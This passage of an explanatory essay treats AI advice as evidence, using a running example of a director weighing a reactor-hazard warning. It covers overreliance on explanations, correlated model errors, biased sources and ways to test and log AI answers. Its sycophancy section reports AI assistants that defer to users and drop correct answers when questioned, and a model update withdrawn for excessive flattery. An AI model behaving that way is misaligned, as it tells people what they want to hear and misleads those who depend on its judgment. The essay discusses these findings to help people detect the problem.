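Many warnings come with an explanation but no way to reproduce the problem. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people received an AI's advice while judging whether reviews were positive and answering law school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that explanations do not seem to reduce overreliance and may increase it. This is consistent with the results described earlier, in which written explanations did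 not help people resist bad advice and doctors often gave up correct answers when a wrong one came with a convincing citation.

An explanation that only persuades people can still look useful in an experiment. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI, and explanations raise how often they accept correct advice from 70% to 80%, and wrong advice from 50% to 60%.

| AI's advice | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
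|---|---|---|
| Right in 80 of 100 cases | 66 | 72 |
| Right in 20 of 100 cases | 54 | 48 |

People are no better at telling good advice from bad in either row. They do better when the advice is usually right and worse when it is usually wrong. Flags for rare hazards are usually wrong, so persuasive explanations would lead to many needless redesigns. The explanations would do little harm if accepting a flag meant only ordering a cheap test.

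An explanation is more useful if checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. "Step seven releases heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it above 90°C" gives the director's engineers a calculation to repeat, whereas "The reaction may become unstable" gives them nothing to check. But a long explanation can take too much work to check. Stenberg complains that AI reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice.

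How people read a report matters as well as what it says. Amin and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked it less. A company could ask an engineer to assess the reaction before opening the AI's report.

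### Second opinions that share errors

A second AI's agreement with a warning means little if both systems make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

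Shared training data is one likely reason. Another is that people and models alike easily mistake some wrong answers for right ones. Either way, the second model's agreement gives the director weaker evidence than it seems to. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from chemical designs, so it can't be used to calculate how often two models would raise the same false alarm about a reactor.

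AI tools differ somewhat in the problems they find. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability and about twenty other bugs in curl after several other AI tools had already scanned it. A second model may therefore be more useful for finding new hazards than for confirming one already reported.

People often miss overlap between their sources. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though the two partly draw on the same evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the AI's effect on the decision is its marginal value minus a penalty for how badly the person combines the sources. The marginal value is v(A, H) − v(H), where v(H) is how much the person's own information could reduce the expected loss if used perfectly, and v(A, H) is how much both sources together could. The AI makes decisions worse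 whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

The effect of AI assistance depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is low, the AI helps even a person who ignores the overlap. When it is moderate, a weak AI does harm because the person counts the shared evidence twice, and only a more capable AI makes up for that. When it is high, assistance never gives the best result, and the decision should go to the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone. These results assume that people never learn to allow for the overlap, though training might teach them to.

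True information can do harm, as the director's two flags show. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of a hazard is still only about 3%, and without a test the director should proceed. But a director who assumed the systems were independent would estimate the chance at 24% and order the redesign, which is about $1.8 million worse on average than proceeding.

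The best second opinion relies on different evidence. An engineer who has not read the AI's report is better than one who has, and an AI with access to another plant's records is better than one that reads the same design file. A heat-release test is better still, because its result doesn't depend on what the models learned in training.

### Warnings from an interested party

People also discount a warning when they think the sender gains from it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want slightly different things.

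Suppose the danger of a project is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only a safety consultant can see it. The director wants the level of precaution to equal the danger, while the consultant wants it to be 0.1 higher than the danger. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and the level it wants.

The director can't take the consultant's number at face value, because the consultant would then add 0.1 to it. If the director subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the consultant would add 0.2. The consultant can credibly convey only whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high". The director then chooses a precaution in the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the consultant would like a precaution of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so either report suits the consultant equally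 well. The consultant prefers the lower precaution when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, and so has nothing to gain by lying. If their preferred precautions differed by 0.25 or more, the consultant could convey nothing.

If the director can't tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one, both face the same problem. But the model leaves out reputation, and a consultant who expects someone to check the warning later has a reason not to exaggerate.

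People who report flaws to curl tend to exaggerate their severity, as expected. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The curl team relies on this in its new policy, which lets reporters publicly post flaws they consider minor. Exaggeration can be unintentional. When outside reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they agreed with that rating for 62.4%.

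Anthropic benefits if people believe its models find dangerous flaws, and in May Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was primarily marketing. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in this field. Readers can inspect the published flaws themselves, so they don't have to decide whom to trust about them.

Decision-makers can calculate how much to discount a warning from a source that stands to gain from it. Suppose the AI's supplier also sells cooling equipment, and this raises the AI's false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% while it still catches 90% of hazards. A flag would then multiply the odds of a hazard by 3 instead of 18. If one project in 1,000 is hazardous, a flagged project would have only a 0.3% chance of being hazardous, which is too low to justify even the $50,000 test.

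A bias against warning makes a warning more credible. Suppose the supplier would lose money if the project stopped, and its AI flags only 30% of hazardous projects and 1% of safe ones. A flag would multiply the odds that the project is hazardous by 30, but silence would reduce them by less than a third. A developer's AI therefore deserves particular attention when it warns about the developer's own product and very little when it offers reassurance.

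### Models that tell users what they want to hear

An AI can also be biased towards whatever its user wants. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all five tended to defer to users, often withdrawing correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

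Those models are old, but newer ones may have the same problem. One example may be the gap, in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, between the advice ChatGPT-5.5 gave when asked directly and the advice it gave in conversation. The experiment does not establish that sycophancy caused the gap, because the people in those conversations also gave the model information that the direct question left out.

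If the AI tends to agree with the director, a warning that it repeats after the director has argued against it is stronger evidence than the original warning. If the AI instead reassures the director after that argument, the reassurance is very weak evidence.

Letting the safety engineer control the AI's instructions would help here too, particularly if the engineer removed anything from the documents that reveals what the director hopes to hear. But the engineer may want to find hazards, and the AI could please the engineer instead. The company could test for this by asking the same question in separate sessions, hinting in some that the user expects the reaction to be safe and in others that the user expects it to be dangerous. If the answers follow the hints, they are weak evidence about the reaction.

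Keeping a full log of the sessions also helps, because it lets the board see every answer. Suppose the reaction is hazardous and the AI wrongly calls it safe in 20% of sessions, independently each time. A director who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one "safe" answer to show the board. If the board saw all five answers, the chance that most of them would be "safe" is about 6%. Real sessions with one model are not independent, and a model that has misunderstood the chemistry may be wrong in all five. Consistent answers therefore show only that the result was not a fluke of one conversation.

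The log has to be hard to alter, and the director's company could protect it with the method Anthropic uses for its ledger. Before Anthropic publishes a flaw, it posts a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the full description. When the description appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic also keeps the hashes of findings it withdraws, so readers can count them. The director's company could give its board a hash of each AI report on the day the report arrives. The board could then detect whether anyone had softened the report after an accident or exaggerated it to win an argument. A hash can't show that a warning was true or that the company logged every warning.

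### Hazards with no cheap test

Some hazards have no safe or affordable test. Waiting to see whether a user will commit violence risks letting it happen, and testing a runaway reaction at full scale would cause the accident. Smaller checks can still change the estimated probability of harm enough to affect the decision.

A small-scale trial works well if people understand how the hazard changes with size. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall through which to lose heat. A reaction that stays cool in a flask could therefore overheat in the plant, so watching only whether the flask overheats could falsely reassure people. Engineers can use the flask to measure how much heat the reaction gives off, then put that figure into a calculation for the full-size vessel.

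Another approach is to ask an expert about the one step in the AI's argument that people dispute. Suppose the warning depends on a by-product building up in the reactor. The engineers think there is a 5% chance of this, and a 60% chance of an accident if it happens. The overall probability of an accident from this cause is 3%, too low to justify the redesign. An expert who could say for certain whether the by-product builds up would either raise that probability to 60% or rule out this particular danger. With the costs assumed earlier, that answer would be worth up to $1.9 million. Even an expert who was sometimes wrong could easily be worth a few days' fees.

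Specialists can check an AI's warning only if the AI breaks its argument into steps they can judge separately. The safety engineer should choose which disputed step to send to an expert, because a director could send the strongest part of the design and omit the weakest. The engineer should ask a neutral question, such as "How much of this by-product would remain after six hours?", without revealing what either the AI or the director thinks.

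Refuting the argument doesn't prove that the reaction is safe, since it could run away for another reason. If the expert can't settle whether the AI was right either, the company can still try to reduce the damage from an accident, such as by running the first batches at a tenth of the planned volume with extra cooling.
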